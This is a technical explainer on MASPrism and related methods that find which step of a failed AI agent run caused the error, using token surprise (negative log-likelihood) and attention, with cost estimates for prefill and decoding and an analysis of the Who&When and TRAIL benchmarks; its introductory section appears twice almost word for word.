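# Diagnosing agent failures from a prefill pass: negative log-likelihood and attention without decoding

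## Agent traces, failed runs and what a model computes while reading

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by writing messages, calling tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, reading the results and choosing the next action. Some systems split the work among several agents, so that one plans while others search or write code. When a run ends in a wrong answer, the developer wants to know which step went wrong. Researchers call identifying that step failure attribution, and the usual way to automate it is to have another language model read the log and write a diagnosis.

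A language model may not need to write out a diagnosis of a failed run. As it reads a text, before it writes anything, it computes how predictable each token was and how strongly each token drew on earlier ones. *MASPrism* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses both to produce a ranked list of suspect steps.

### Traces, sources and symptoms

A trace, which many authors call a "trajectory", is the ordered record of one agent run's messages, actions and tool results. Each entry is a step, usually one agent's action or message together with the result it received. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says a full step contains the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the concrete action it took, and what the environment returned. The paper reports that runs that repair a software project often take more than 40 steps. A long trace can exceed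 a hundred thousand tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

The cause of an agent's failure is hard to find because the step where the failure shows is often not the step that caused it. The length of the trace also makes the search tedious. A conventional program may throw an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can make a mistake and continue without raising an error. Huo and colleagues note that in a trace of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. Each agent takes earlier output as its input, so a plausible but wrong fact can pass through many steps, each reasonable given its input, before something contradicts it.

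In an invented run, a user asks an agent how many people lived in a certain town in the year its bridge opened. That year was 1937.

1. A planner sets the task: find the year, then look up that year in a population table.
2. A search agent records that the bridge opened in 1973.
3. A coder writes a script that pulls the row for 1973.
4. The tool returns an error, because the table ends at 1950.
5. Another agent retries with the row for 1950 and answers that the bridge opened in 1950, contradicting the note from step 2.

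Step 2 is the source step, the one that introduced the mistake. Steps 4 and 5 are symptom steps, where the failure becomes visible. Step 3 passes the wrong year along, but it is neither a source nor a symptom, because the coder had no reason to doubt the year and the script follows the plan. Step 2 also looks harmless. Many bridges opened in 1973, and if the log holds only the agent's note and not the web page behind it, nothing in the trace up to that point contradicts the note, so someone skimming for trouble would stop at step 4.

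*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "downstream contamination" for cases where later steps inherit a mistake and can show stronger signs of failure than the step where it occurred. A method that scores each step by itself therefore tends to pick a step too late in the trace. In one real case from the paper, a web agent makes a wrong click at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends the following steps on recovery attempts that also go wrong.

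Scoring an answer requires a precise definition of "the step that caused it". In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the example run, putting 1937 into either step 2 or step 3 leads to success, so the definition needs the word "earliest" to single out step 2. In practice, a person reading a log has to imagine the corrected run, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe such labels as costly and often ambiguous. That seems to me a fair concern about any benchmark built this way.

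## Agent traces, failed runs and what a model computes while reading

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by writing messages, calling tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, reading the results and choosing the next action. Some systems split the work among several agents, so that one plans while others search or write code. When a run ends in a wrong answer, the developer wants to know which step went wrong. Researchers call identifying that step failure attribution, and a common way to automate it is to have another language model read the run's log and write a diagnosis.

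Diagnosing a failed agent run may not require a model to write out a diagnosis. As a language model reads a text, before it generates any output, it computes how predictable each piece is and how strongly each piece draws on earlier ones. *MASPrism* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses both to produce a ranked list of suspect steps.

### Traces, sources and symptoms

A trace (often called a "trajectory") is the ordered record of the messages, actions and tool results in one agent run. Each entry is a step, usually one agent's action or message and the result it received. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists what a full step contains: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. Runs that resolve an issue in a software project often exceed 40 steps, and a long trace can exceed a hundred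 thousand tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

Long traces are tedious to search, but the harder problem is that the step where a failure shows is often not the step that caused it. A conventional program may throw an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can make a mistake and continue without reporting an error. Huo and colleagues note that in a trace of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. Because agents take earlier output as input, a plausible but false statement can pass through many steps, each reasonable given its input, before it causes a visible failure.

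In an invented run, a user asks how many people lived in a certain town in the year its bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1937.

1. A planner sets the task: find the year, then look up that year in a population table.
2. A search agent records that the bridge opened in 1973.
3. A coder writes a script that pulls the row for 1973.
4. The tool returns an error, because the table ends at 1950.
5. Another agent retries with the row for 1950 and answers that the bridge opened in 1950, contradicting the note from step 2.

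Step 2 is the source step, which introduced the mistake. Steps 4 and 5 are symptom steps, where the failure becomes visible. Step 3 is neither, because although it passes along the wrong year, the coder had no reason to doubt that year and the script does what the plan asked for. Someone skimming for trouble would stop at step 4, because step 2 looks harmless. Many bridges opened in 1973, and if the log holds only the agent's note and not the web page behind it, nothing in the trace up to step 2 contradicts the note.

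Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem downstream contamination. Steps after a mistake are affected by it and can show stronger signs of failure than the step where it occurred, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick one too late in the trace. In one of their real cases, a web agent makes a wrong click at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and goes wrong again in later steps as it tries to recover.

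Scoring an answer requires a more precise definition of the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error counterfactually, as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the example run, putting 1937 into either step 2 or step 3 would lead to success, so the definition needs the word "earliest" to single out step 2. A person who labels a log without rerunning it has to imagine the corrected run, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe such labels as costly and often ambiguous.

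Researchers have three established ways to look for the source of a failure. A prompted judge is a language model that is given the trace and asked to name the step that caused the failure. Replay methods rerun or perturb the execution and estimate from the outcomes which steps were responsible. A trained tracer is a model that has learned the task from failure logs, often ones in which researchers planted the errors.

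Liu and colleagues object that judges and replays take a lot of computation on long traces, and that planted errors may cover only a narrow range of real failures. They are arguing for their own alternative, but the first objection is easy to believe because a replay has to run the tools again and a judge has to generate text about a very long input.

### What a model computes while reading

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The text then continues with one particular token. The probability that the model gave to that token measures how expected it was, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) turns this into a score for surprise:

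NLL(xᵢ) = −log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 scores about 0.11, one at 0.5 scores 0.69, and one at 0.01 scores 4.6. A token given probability 1 would score zero, and there is no upper limit. The log-probability of a whole sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2026), so the scores can be added or averaged over any stretch of text, such as a step.

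A high score does not always indicate an error, though, since a rare surname scores high even when it is correct. In the example run, the error message in step 4 would probably score fairly high because it interrupts an orderly sequence of plan, note and script. There is little reason to expect a high score for "1973" in step 2, because a model without information about the bridge has no strong basis for preferring 1937.

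Attention supplies a signal about connections between tokens. Most current language models are Transformers, networks made of stacked layers. At every layer the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, its hidden state, and an attention mechanism updates that vector with information from earlier tokens. To do so the layer derives a query vector q and a key vector k from each token's hidden state. It multiplies the query of token i with the key of each token j up to and including i, and converts the results into weights with the softmax function:

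αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The sum runs over all positions m from 1 to i, and d is the length of the vectors. Suppose token i can attend to only three tokens and the scaled products are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add to one, so more attention to one token means less for the rest. The layer uses the weights to mix another set of vectors, the values, into the new hidden state of token i.

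A model has many layers, and each layer usually runs several attention mechanisms (heads) side by side. Expressing the attention between two tokens as a single number therefore requires choosing which heads and layers to average. Step-to-step attention requires the same choice, and it aggregates the weights from all tokens of a later step to all tokens of an earlier one. In the example, steps 4 and 5 would ideally put a good deal of weight on step 2, but a high weight on step 3 would be just as natural, because step 3 is closer and also contains the year 1973. Attention weights describe where the model drew information from while reading, but they do not by themselves establish that one step of the agent's run caused another.

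Both signals come from prefill, the first of two phases in which a language model handles a request. In this phase the model processes its entire input in one parallel pass. All the input tokens are already available, so the computation at position 500 does not have to wait for the model to choose a token at position 499. Xiao and Zhu describe the result as a filled key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of every input token for later tokens to reuse. In the second phase, decoding, the model generates its output one token at a time, and each new token must join the context before the computation of the next can start. A diagnosis from prefill signals avoids this sequential work, which a written diagnosis requires.

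Calculating NLL takes some computation beyond an ordinary prefill pass. According to Xiao and Zhu, common implementations do not compute the log-probability of the input, because answering a prompt requires only the probabilities of the output tokens. Obtaining NLL means also applying the model's output layer at every position of the trace, but it requires no decoding.

The model that reads the trace, here called the reader model, can be different from the model that acted. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that a reader model with public weights can therefore process the logs of proprietary agents, whose internal states outsiders cannot inspect. Liu and colleagues use Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with about 0.6 billion parameters. When the two models differ, the NLL of a step measures how unlikely the text was under the reader model, which may be only weakly related to how uncertain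 the acting agent was when writing it.

### Two benchmarks of annotated traces

Testing any of this requires traces in which people have marked the errors. Liu and colleagues use two benchmarks, Who&When and TRAIL, which differ in what they count as a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three human annotators labelled 184 logs, marking in each the one agent and the one step responsible for the decisive error. In 126 of the logs, an algorithm assembled the team of agents. These logs average 8.72 steps and never exceed 10. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system, and average 51.60 steps, ranging from 5 to 130. This difference in length matters when interpreting any result, because a shortlist of five steps covers more than half of an average algorithm-generated log but only about a tenth of an average hand-crafted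 one.

For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each trace consists of spans, which are single logged operations such as a model call or a tool call. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through the spans and marked every error they could find. They recorded 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace, each with a category, the evidence and an impact rating of low, medium or high.

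Most of TRAIL consists of runs on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and tool use. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes the agents in these runs as a manager and a search agent to which it delegates. The rest of TRAIL consists of runs on SWE-bench, where a single coding agent tries to fix real GitHub issues. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes these coding traces as markedly longer, with more tool calls per task. Using GPT-4.1's tokenizer, Deshpande and colleagues count an average of about 287,000 tokens per raw GAIA trace and about 617,000 per raw SWE-bench trace. Many models cannot process inputs that long.

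A hit on TRAIL is a weaker finding than a hit on Who&When, because a method that names an annotated span has found an error that may not be the reason the run failed. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of TRAIL's 841 annotations, and many of these may not have decided the outcome. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* counts 570 errors in the GAIA part, of which annotators rated 120 as low-impact and 270 as high-impact.

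The number of spans a method has to choose from is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report averages of 30.59 spans per GAIA trace and 33.77 per SWE-bench trace. Deshpande and colleagues report a similar 32.58 for SWE-bench but only 8.28 for GAIA. That lower figure is hard to reconcile with their own quality check, which covered 697 spans in 33 GAIA traces, or about 21 each. OpenTelemetry spans can be nested, so the two teams may have counted at different levels, but that is a guess. The gap matters because Liu and colleagues submit up to ten locations per trace for scoring, which is about a third of the choices if a trace has 31 spans and all of them if it has eight.

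## What is saved by not decoding

Generating a written diagnosis also begins with a prefill pass, so a method that stops after prefill saves only the decoding. How much this saving matters depends on the length of the trace and how many requests the machine handles at once.

### Why the two phases run into different limits

To run a language model, a processor must load the model's weights from memory and multiply them by the hidden states of the tokens. In prefill, it can load a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of input tokens, but a decoding step has only one new token per request. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DistServe* that such a step still moves about as much data as a prefill pass, because it needs all the weights again. It also has to read the key-value cache of the earlier tokens.

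Engineers describe this difference with arithmetic intensity, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a computation performs per byte moved. Each processor has a critical intensity, equal to its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Work below that value is bandwidth-bound, and work above it is compute-bound (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured intensity on Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, it fell from about 95 FLOP per byte in prefill to about 8 in decoding.

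Prefill does not need a long input to reach the arithmetic limit. Zhong and colleagues found that 512 tokens nearly saturate an A100 running a 13-billion-parameter model. Small models can be an exception. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that memory access and synchronisation kept an 8-billion-parameter model below the limit in prefill when it handled few requests at a time. MASPrism's reader model is less than a tenth that size.

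### A worked example

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters stored in 16-bit precision, so that its weights occupy 16 GB, runs on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion FLOP per second and reads 1 TB of memory per second. The input is 17,748 tokens long and the written diagnosis is 620 tokens long. Liu and colleagues recorded these averages for A2P, the prompted judge whose running cost they compare with MASPrism's.

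Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. If arithmetic alone limits prefill and reading the weights alone limits decoding, then:

Prefill: 17,748 × 2 × 8 × 10⁹ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 2.8 s

Decoding: 620 × 16 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 10¹² bytes/s ≈ 9.9 s

Decoding takes more than three quarters of the time although it handles about 3% of the tokens. Reading the weights for one output token takes 16 ms, while the arithmetic on them takes 0.16 ms, so the arithmetic units are idle for about 99% of decoding.

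The estimate leaves out attention. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon et al., 2026) gives the size of the key-value cache for one token at one layer as 2 × n × d × b bytes, where n is the number of key-value heads, d the length of each head's vectors and b the bytes per number. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and vectors of length 128, so its cache takes about 131 kB per token over all layers, or 2.3 GB for this input. Rereading the cache at every step raises decoding time to about 11.4 s. Comparing each token with all the earlier ones adds about 0.8 s to prefill, bringing it to 3.7 s. The written diagnosis then takes 15 s in total, so stopping after prefill makes the job about four times faster.

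This advantage shrinks on very long traces because the attention part of prefill grows with the square of the input length. If the same model could process a whole raw GAIA trace from TRAIL, which averages about 287,000 tokens, prefill would take roughly 260 s and writing a 620-token diagnosis about 33 s. Skipping the written diagnosis would save only about a ninth of the total time, and shortening the input would save far more.

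### Batching and prefix caching

So far the GPU has processed one trace at a time. Providers usually batch requests, so each decoding step reads the weights once and produces one token for every request in the batch. If the example machine decodes 16 diagnoses together, each step reads 16 GB of weights and 37 GB of cached keys and values, takes about 53 ms and produces 16 tokens. Decoding then takes about 2.1 s of machine time per diagnosis, less than prefill takes, although each user waits 33 s for the text.

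Increasing the batch size has diminishing returns for decoding because every request has its own cache, and reading that cache takes about 1.4 s per diagnosis in the example, however many requests share the weights. Prefill hardly benefits from batching when inputs are long. *Inference without Interference* (2024) reports that prefill throughput stays flat once the input has saturated the processor, whereas decoding throughput keeps rising with batch size until it reaches the memory bandwidth limit.

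Published measurements fit the batched case better than the single-request case. *PrefillOnly* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia H100 took 1.5 times as long to handle a request with 2,048 input and 256 output tokens as one with the same input and a single output token. The formulas above would give a ratio above ten for a single request, so the measurement presumably reflects batching. In tests with fixed batches and 128 output tokens, Wang and colleagues found that prefill began to take longer than decoding at around 2,000 input tokens. In Zhong and colleagues' test, with 512 input and 64 output tokens and limits on response time, one A100 could handle 5.6 requests per second when doing only prefill and 10 when doing only decoding. Decoding therefore used a little over half as much GPU time per request as prefill.

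*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), a study of real requests to hosted models, found that most have more input tokens than output tokens, and that prefill remains an important part of the cost even where decoding takes most of the running time. A2P is well towards the prefill-heavy end, with about 29 input tokens for each output token.

Prefix caching reduces prefill time. A serving engine such as vLLM keeps the keys and values from earlier requests and reuses them when a new request begins with the same tokens. Wang and colleagues found that prefill time grows almost linearly with the number of uncached tokens, for inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Caching therefore helps when a judge model is given several questions about one trace. It doesn't speed up decoding the answers, so decoding takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

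Prefix caching saves less when a method needs NLL, because the cache holds keys and values but not the probabilities of the input tokens. According to an older vLLM user guide, requesting those probabilities triggers recomputation even when the prefix is already cached. A developer could store the NLL values too, but could reuse them only for text that the model has already processed in exactly the same context. MASPrism makes two prefill passes over differently shortened versions of a trace, each with its own opening instruction, so the second pass could reuse almost nothing from the first.

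### MASPrism's measured cost

Liu and colleagues measured MASPrism and A2P on the hand-crafted part of Who&When. They ran A2P on one trace at a time to match MASPrism's sequential use of a single GPU.

| | MASPrism | A2P |
|---|---|---|
| Reader model | Qwen3-0.6B | GLM-5.1 |
| Where it ran | local RTX 5090 GPU | hosted API |
| Input tokens per trace | 7,066 | 17,748 |
| Output tokens per trace | 0 | 620 |
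| Mean time per trace | 2.66 s | 17.82 s |

Liu and colleagues give the ratio of the two times as 6.69 and describe the lower latency as consistent with avoiding "the costly decode phase". But MASPrism also uses a much smaller model, reads 60% fewer tokens and avoids whatever time the API spends on queues and network traffic.

Of these differences, model size probably saves the most arithmetic. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, has 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active per token. If GLM-5.1 is similar, it does about 67 times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-0.6B. The shorter input reduces the arithmetic by a further factor of 2.5. Dropping 620 output tokens from a job that has already processed 17,748 tokens saves about 3%.

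Those factors do not apply to time, because a provider can spread a large model over many GPUs and decoding is slow for reasons other than arithmetic. GLM-5.2 outputs 103 tokens per second, according to the same article. At that speed, writing 620 tokens would take about 6 s, a third of A2P's 17.82 s, so A2P would be about 1.5 times faster without it. This is a rough guess, because GLM-5.1 may have run at a different speed in the test.

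MASPrism's own running time is also hard to interpret. Passing 7,066 tokens through 0.6 billion parameters takes about 8.5 trillion FLOP, which a GPU sustaining 100 TFLOP/s would finish in under 0.1 s. The measured time is 2.66 s, about thirty times as long. Liu and colleagues do not break the time down, but extracting and storing the attention weights may account for part of the gap, and a small model may use the GPU inefficiently. A better implementation might run much faster.

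Liu and colleagues did not compare the same model, hardware and input with and without a written diagnosis, so their results don't isolate the effect of decoding. In the worked example, which uses the same 8-billion-parameter reader throughout, dropping the diagnosis cuts the time for a single request from 15 s to 3.7 s. Shortening the input to 7,066 tokens then cuts it to about 1.3 s. When 16 diagnoses are decoded together, dropping them cuts machine time per trace only from 5.7 s to 3.7 s.

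### A judge that answers with a step number

A developer can have a prompted judge output only the number of the step that caused the failure, which also avoids nearly all decoding. The prefill pass already yields the probabilities for the first output token, so a one-token answer needs no decoding step. A two-token step number needs one decoding step, which adds 18 ms in the worked example.

Su, Ruwase and colleagues (2026), in *ZeRO-Prefill*, define this kind of request formally. Given an input c and a set C of permitted answer tokens, the system makes one prefill pass and returns

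t* = argmax over t in C of logit(t | c)

The logit is the score a model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For failure attribution, c would be the trace followed by the question, and C would hold one label for each step. Sorting the labels by logit gives a ranked list, much like MASPrism's output.

The same paper describes a second arrangement that suits tasks where several answers can be right, as on TRAIL. The model receives a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate. All the questions share a long prefix, here the trace, so the model can process the trace once and reuse its cache. In the worked example, a 50-token question would add about 8 ms of arithmetic on the weights, or 0.4 s in total for a trace of 50 steps.

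Answering requests from a single prefill pass is already common. Su and colleagues report that such requests account for 65.3% of all input tokens in one production cluster. PrefillOnly, a serving engine that Du and colleagues built for these requests, can keep the key-value cache for one layer at a time instead of for all of them, because no long decoding phase will need it. It handled up to four times as many requests per second as the engines they compared it with. It returns probabilities for the permitted answers, which is enough for a step-number judge, but MASPrism needs the NLL of every input token and the attention between steps.

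Avoiding decoding therefore doesn't give NLL and attention an advantage over judges in general. The remaining question is which is more accurate with the same model and input. Developers could also give a judge MASPrism's shortened input, or run a small judge on a local GPU. Judges are easier to access because they can work through an ordinary API, while MASPrism needs a model whose internal computations are open to the user.

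However, a short answer may be less accurate, because the judge can't write out its reasoning first. Many recent models reason in writing before they answer unless the user turns this off. Doubleword, a company that hosts GLM-5.1, lists step-by-step reasoning as the model's default and "none" as one of the available settings. With the default, a request for a single number could still generate hundreds of tokens.

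Cutting the output saves users of a hosted model much less money than time. In May 2026, Z.ai's *Pricing* page listed its GLM-5.1 model at $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 per million cached input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those rates, an average A2P diagnosis costs about 2.8 cents, including 0.27 cents for its 620 output tokens. A judge that gave only a step number would lower the bill by about 10%. Cutting the input to 7,066 tokens would save about 1.5 cents, more than five times as much.

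Other recent prices follow the same pattern. In August 2026 Doubleword charged $1.05 per million input tokens and $3.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.1, and half as much for jobs that could wait up to 24 hours. In September it charged $1.40 and $4.40 for the newer GLM-5.3. At these prices an output token costs a little over three times as much as an input token, but in the worked example with a single request it takes about a hundred times as much machine time. Batching probably explains most of that difference.

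MASPrism runs on the user's own hardware, so it has no price per token. Assuming a suitable GPU rents for one dollar an hour, 2.66 s would cost about 0.07 cents, roughly a fortieth of the price of an A2P diagnosis. Most of the difference comes from the small model and the shortened input.

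## Measuring how surprising each step is

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the simpler of MASPrism's two signals to compute, and the idea behind it is older than AI agents. In the 2010s, software engineering researchers found that buggy lines of code tend to be less predictable to a statistical language model than correct ones.

### From a trace to one score per step

The calculation takes five operations.

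1. Write the trace as one string and record where each step begins and ends.
2. Split the string into tokens and run one forward pass of the reader model over all of them.
3. Pair the output at each position with the token at the next position.
4. Calculate that token's NLL from the probability that the output gave to it.
5. Average the results over the tokens of each step.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues put the task description first, then each step's agent name, number and content, with a blank line between steps. The reader model can soon predict the names and numbers, so including these labels in the average lowers a short step's score more than a long one's. A developer can avoid this by keeping the labels in the input but leaving them out of the average.

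The shift in the third operation is easy to get wrong. A model's output at position i predicts token i + 1, so code that compares it with token i runs without an error but produces meaningless scores. The first token has no prediction, so Xiao and Zhu place a fixed start symbol in front of the text and ignore the symbol's probability.

Liu and colleagues write the score of step i as

Nᵢ = (1 / |Tᵢ|) Σ ℓₜ

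where Tᵢ is the set of tokens in the step, |Tᵢ| their number, and ℓₜ the NLL of token t given everything before it. The sum runs over all tokens in Tᵢ.

A language model predicts each token only from earlier text, so one pass over the whole trace gives each step the same score as a separate pass that stops at the end of that step. Later evidence can't change the score of an earlier step. In the example run about the bridge, the contradiction in step 5 can't raise the NLL of step 2.

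Some traces are too long for the reader model. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues limit the input to 8,192 tokens and drop the oldest steps until it fits, always keeping the task description. MASPrism instead keeps the opening of every step. Both choices affect the scores. Dropping step 2 from the example would remove the note that step 5 contradicts, so step 5 would probably score lower.

### Memory for the output scores

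The output layer produces a score for every vocabulary entry at every position. Qwen3-0.6B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 entries, so a trace of 8,000 tokens yields about 1.2 billion scores. At 4 bytes each (32-bit precision), they occupy about 4.9 GB, four times as much as the model's weights in 16-bit precision. A simple implementation of softmax then writes a second array of the same size. For a raw GAIA trace of 287,000 tokens, the scores alone would take about 175 GB.

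NLL is one number per position, so a program doesn't need to store all 152,000 scores for every position. It can keep the hidden states, which take about 16 MB for 8,000 tokens, and apply the output layer to 512 positions at a time. Each chunk of scores takes about 0.3 GB, and the program discards it after extracting the 512 NLL values. Chunking doesn't change the result, apart from rounding, because the scores at a position depend only on the hidden state at that position.

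Chunking reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic. The output layer of Qwen3-0.6B is a matrix of about 156 million numbers, roughly a quarter of the model's parameters. Applying it at every position takes about a third as much arithmetic as applying the other weights. The proportion is smaller in large models, where the output layer makes up less of the parameter count.

Liu and colleagues ran out of memory on 73 of the 117 GAIA traces and 11 of the 58 hand-crafted ones when they passed each raw trace through the model in a single pass. Their program also extracted attention weights, whose number grows with the square of the input length, so chunking the output scores might not have prevented these failures.

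### Access to the probabilities of input tokens

A developer who loads an open-weight model in a library such as PyTorch can compute NLL directly. Serving engines usually return log-probabilities for generated text but need an extra setting to return them for the input.

By default, SGLang, an open-source serving engine, returns log-probabilities only for output tokens. To get them for the whole input, a request has to turn on `return_logprob` and set `logprob_start_len` to 0 instead of the default −1.

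The corresponding setting in vLLM is `prompt_logprobs`. According to the vLLM forum answer *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, it returns a dictionary of log-probabilities for each position in the prompt. By default, vLLM reports log-probabilities before adjustments such as temperature, which controls how varied generated text is. These unadjusted values are the right ones for NLL, because a temperature setting would change a step's score even though its text stayed the same.

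NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes two ways to get prompt scores from its engine, TensorRT-LLM. `return_context_logits` returns the complete scores for the prompt, so it can produce the multi-gigabyte array described above. `prompt_logprobs` returns the N highest log-probabilities at each position. A very surprising token is unlikely to be among those N, so a developer should check that the engine also returns the log-probability of the token that actually occurred.

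Hosted services are more restrictive. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* describes log-probabilities for generated tokens as standard in OpenAI's widely copied format, and log-probabilities for prompt tokens as a vLLM extension. DeepInfra, which hosts models for other companies, documents log-probabilities for each generated token. An API that returns log-probabilities only for generated tokens can't score a finished log, because the log is sent as the prompt.

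A developer who plans ahead can get part of the surprise signal without a separate reader model. The agent program can store the log-probabilities of the agent's messages as the acting model generates them, which takes almost no extra computation. These values don't cover tool results, because the model receives that text as input.

### Averages, peaks and different kinds of text

Suppose the reader model assigns the following probabilities to the tokens of two short steps in the example run. Step 2 contains the wrong year, and step 4 is the error message.

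| Step 2 | Probability | NLL | Step 4 | Probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.9 | 0.11 | The | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| opened | 0.6 | 0.51 | table | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| in | 0.3 | 1.20 | ends | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1973 | 0.05 | 3.00 | at | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1950 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| **Mean** | | **1.01** | | | **2.81** |

Ranking the steps by mean NLL puts step 4 well above step 2. The wrong year in step 2 has an NLL of 3.00, but the four predictable tokens around it pull the average down. The effect is stronger in longer steps. In a note of 100 tokens where the other 99 average 0.5, a token with an NLL of 3.00 raises the mean only to 0.525.

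The mean also depends on how the tokenizer splits text. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so each year would take four tokens instead of one. If the probability of the complete year stayed the same, its digits would still add 3.00 to the total for step 2, but the mean over eight tokens would fall from 1.01 to 0.63.

Ranking steps by their highest token score prevents this dilution. In the example, it narrows the gap to 4.61 versus 3.00, but step 4 still ranks first. The maximum also favours long steps. If one token in a hundred scores above 5, a 10-token step has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a 300-token step about 95%. Web addresses, file identifiers and rare surnames can score high even in a run without mistakes.

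A developer could compromise by averaging the highest tenth of the scores in each step. Liu et al. and Nguyen-Thanh et al. both average over all tokens, so their results don't show which rule works best. No such rule helps if the reader model has no information about the bridge, because the correct year might score as high as the wrong one.

Tool results and agent messages are also hard to compare by NLL. Language models tend to predict agent messages well because other language models wrote them, but a search result or a table may be full of names and numbers that can't be predicted from earlier steps. A ranking by NLL can therefore place an ordinary tool result above an agent message that contains the mistake. Comparing each step only with others of its kind would reduce this problem.

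Repetition lowers the score. When an agent repeats a failing command, it often receives the same error message again. The reader model can predict the second copy from the first, so the second scores low even though the failure continues.

The first pass of Liu and colleagues' MASPrism covers only a fixed number of tokens from each step. This makes step lengths more similar but can cut off the most informative line. In a Python error report, for example, the exception's name comes at the end. MASPrism also moves steps that contain words such as "error" or "exception" up the list, so it does not rely on NLL alone to find symptoms.

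Negative log-likelihood also depends on which model reads the trace. If the agent's own model reads it, a confident mistake tends to score low, because the model gave those tokens a high probability when it wrote them. The mistake may score high under a different model that has learned the correct fact, but correct technical text may also score high under a weaker model.

A larger reader model is not reliably better. Liu and colleagues tried three, using all of MASPrism rather than NLL alone. On the GAIA part of TRAIL, the share of annotated error locations recovered rose from 0.591 with Qwen3-0.6B to between 0.621 and 0.660 with the larger models. But on the 58 hand-crafted logs of Who&When, the number of correct first choices fell from 16 to between 11 and 13.

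### How often NLL alone finds an annotated step

In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues ranked the steps of each trace by mean NLL and counted how often an annotated step was among the top five. They used full traces, so the results cover only those that fit in memory. They left out the SWE-bench part of TRAIL because its traces were too long.

The right-hand column below gives an estimate of how often five random picks would succeed.

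| Benchmark | Top-5 hit rate of NLL | Five random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 26.67% | roughly 21–25% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 53.60% | 57–63% |
| TRAIL, GAIA part | 87.50% | 61% or more |

The comparison with chance is firmest for the algorithm-generated logs. They average 8.72 steps, and at that length five random picks include the one labelled step 5 / 8.72 = 57% of the time. The exact figure depends on how the lengths vary, because five picks cover more of a short log, and all of a log with five steps. Since no log has more than ten steps, the chance level must lie between 57% and 63%. NLL's hit rate of 53.60% is no better than chance.

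Dividing 5 by the average length of 51.60 steps understates the chance level for the hand-crafted logs, giving only 10%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report a median of 32 steps, so half the logs are much shorter than the average, and random picks succeed more often in shorter logs. If lengths are spread evenly between 5 and 32 steps in the shorter half and between 32 and 130 in the longer half, five random picks succeed in about 21% of logs.

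The memory limit probably raises that figure. A hit rate of 26.67% on at most 58 logs means the test covered 15, 30 or 45 of them, so at least 13 were missing. If those were the 13 with the most steps, the chance level for the rest is about 25% under the same assumption. In 45 logs, NLL would then have found 12 sources and random picks about 11. The true lengths may be less evenly spread, but the result is only weak evidence that NLL finds sources.

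The 87.50% on GAIA comes from an easier test. A trace counts as a hit if any of its annotated errors is in the top five, and the GAIA part has about five annotated errors per trace. If five of a trace's 31 spans contain an error, five random picks include at least one of them 61% of the time. With 21 spans the chance is 79%, and with eight it is 100%. The traces that fit in memory were presumably shorter than average, so NLL may have had little or no advantage over random picking here either.

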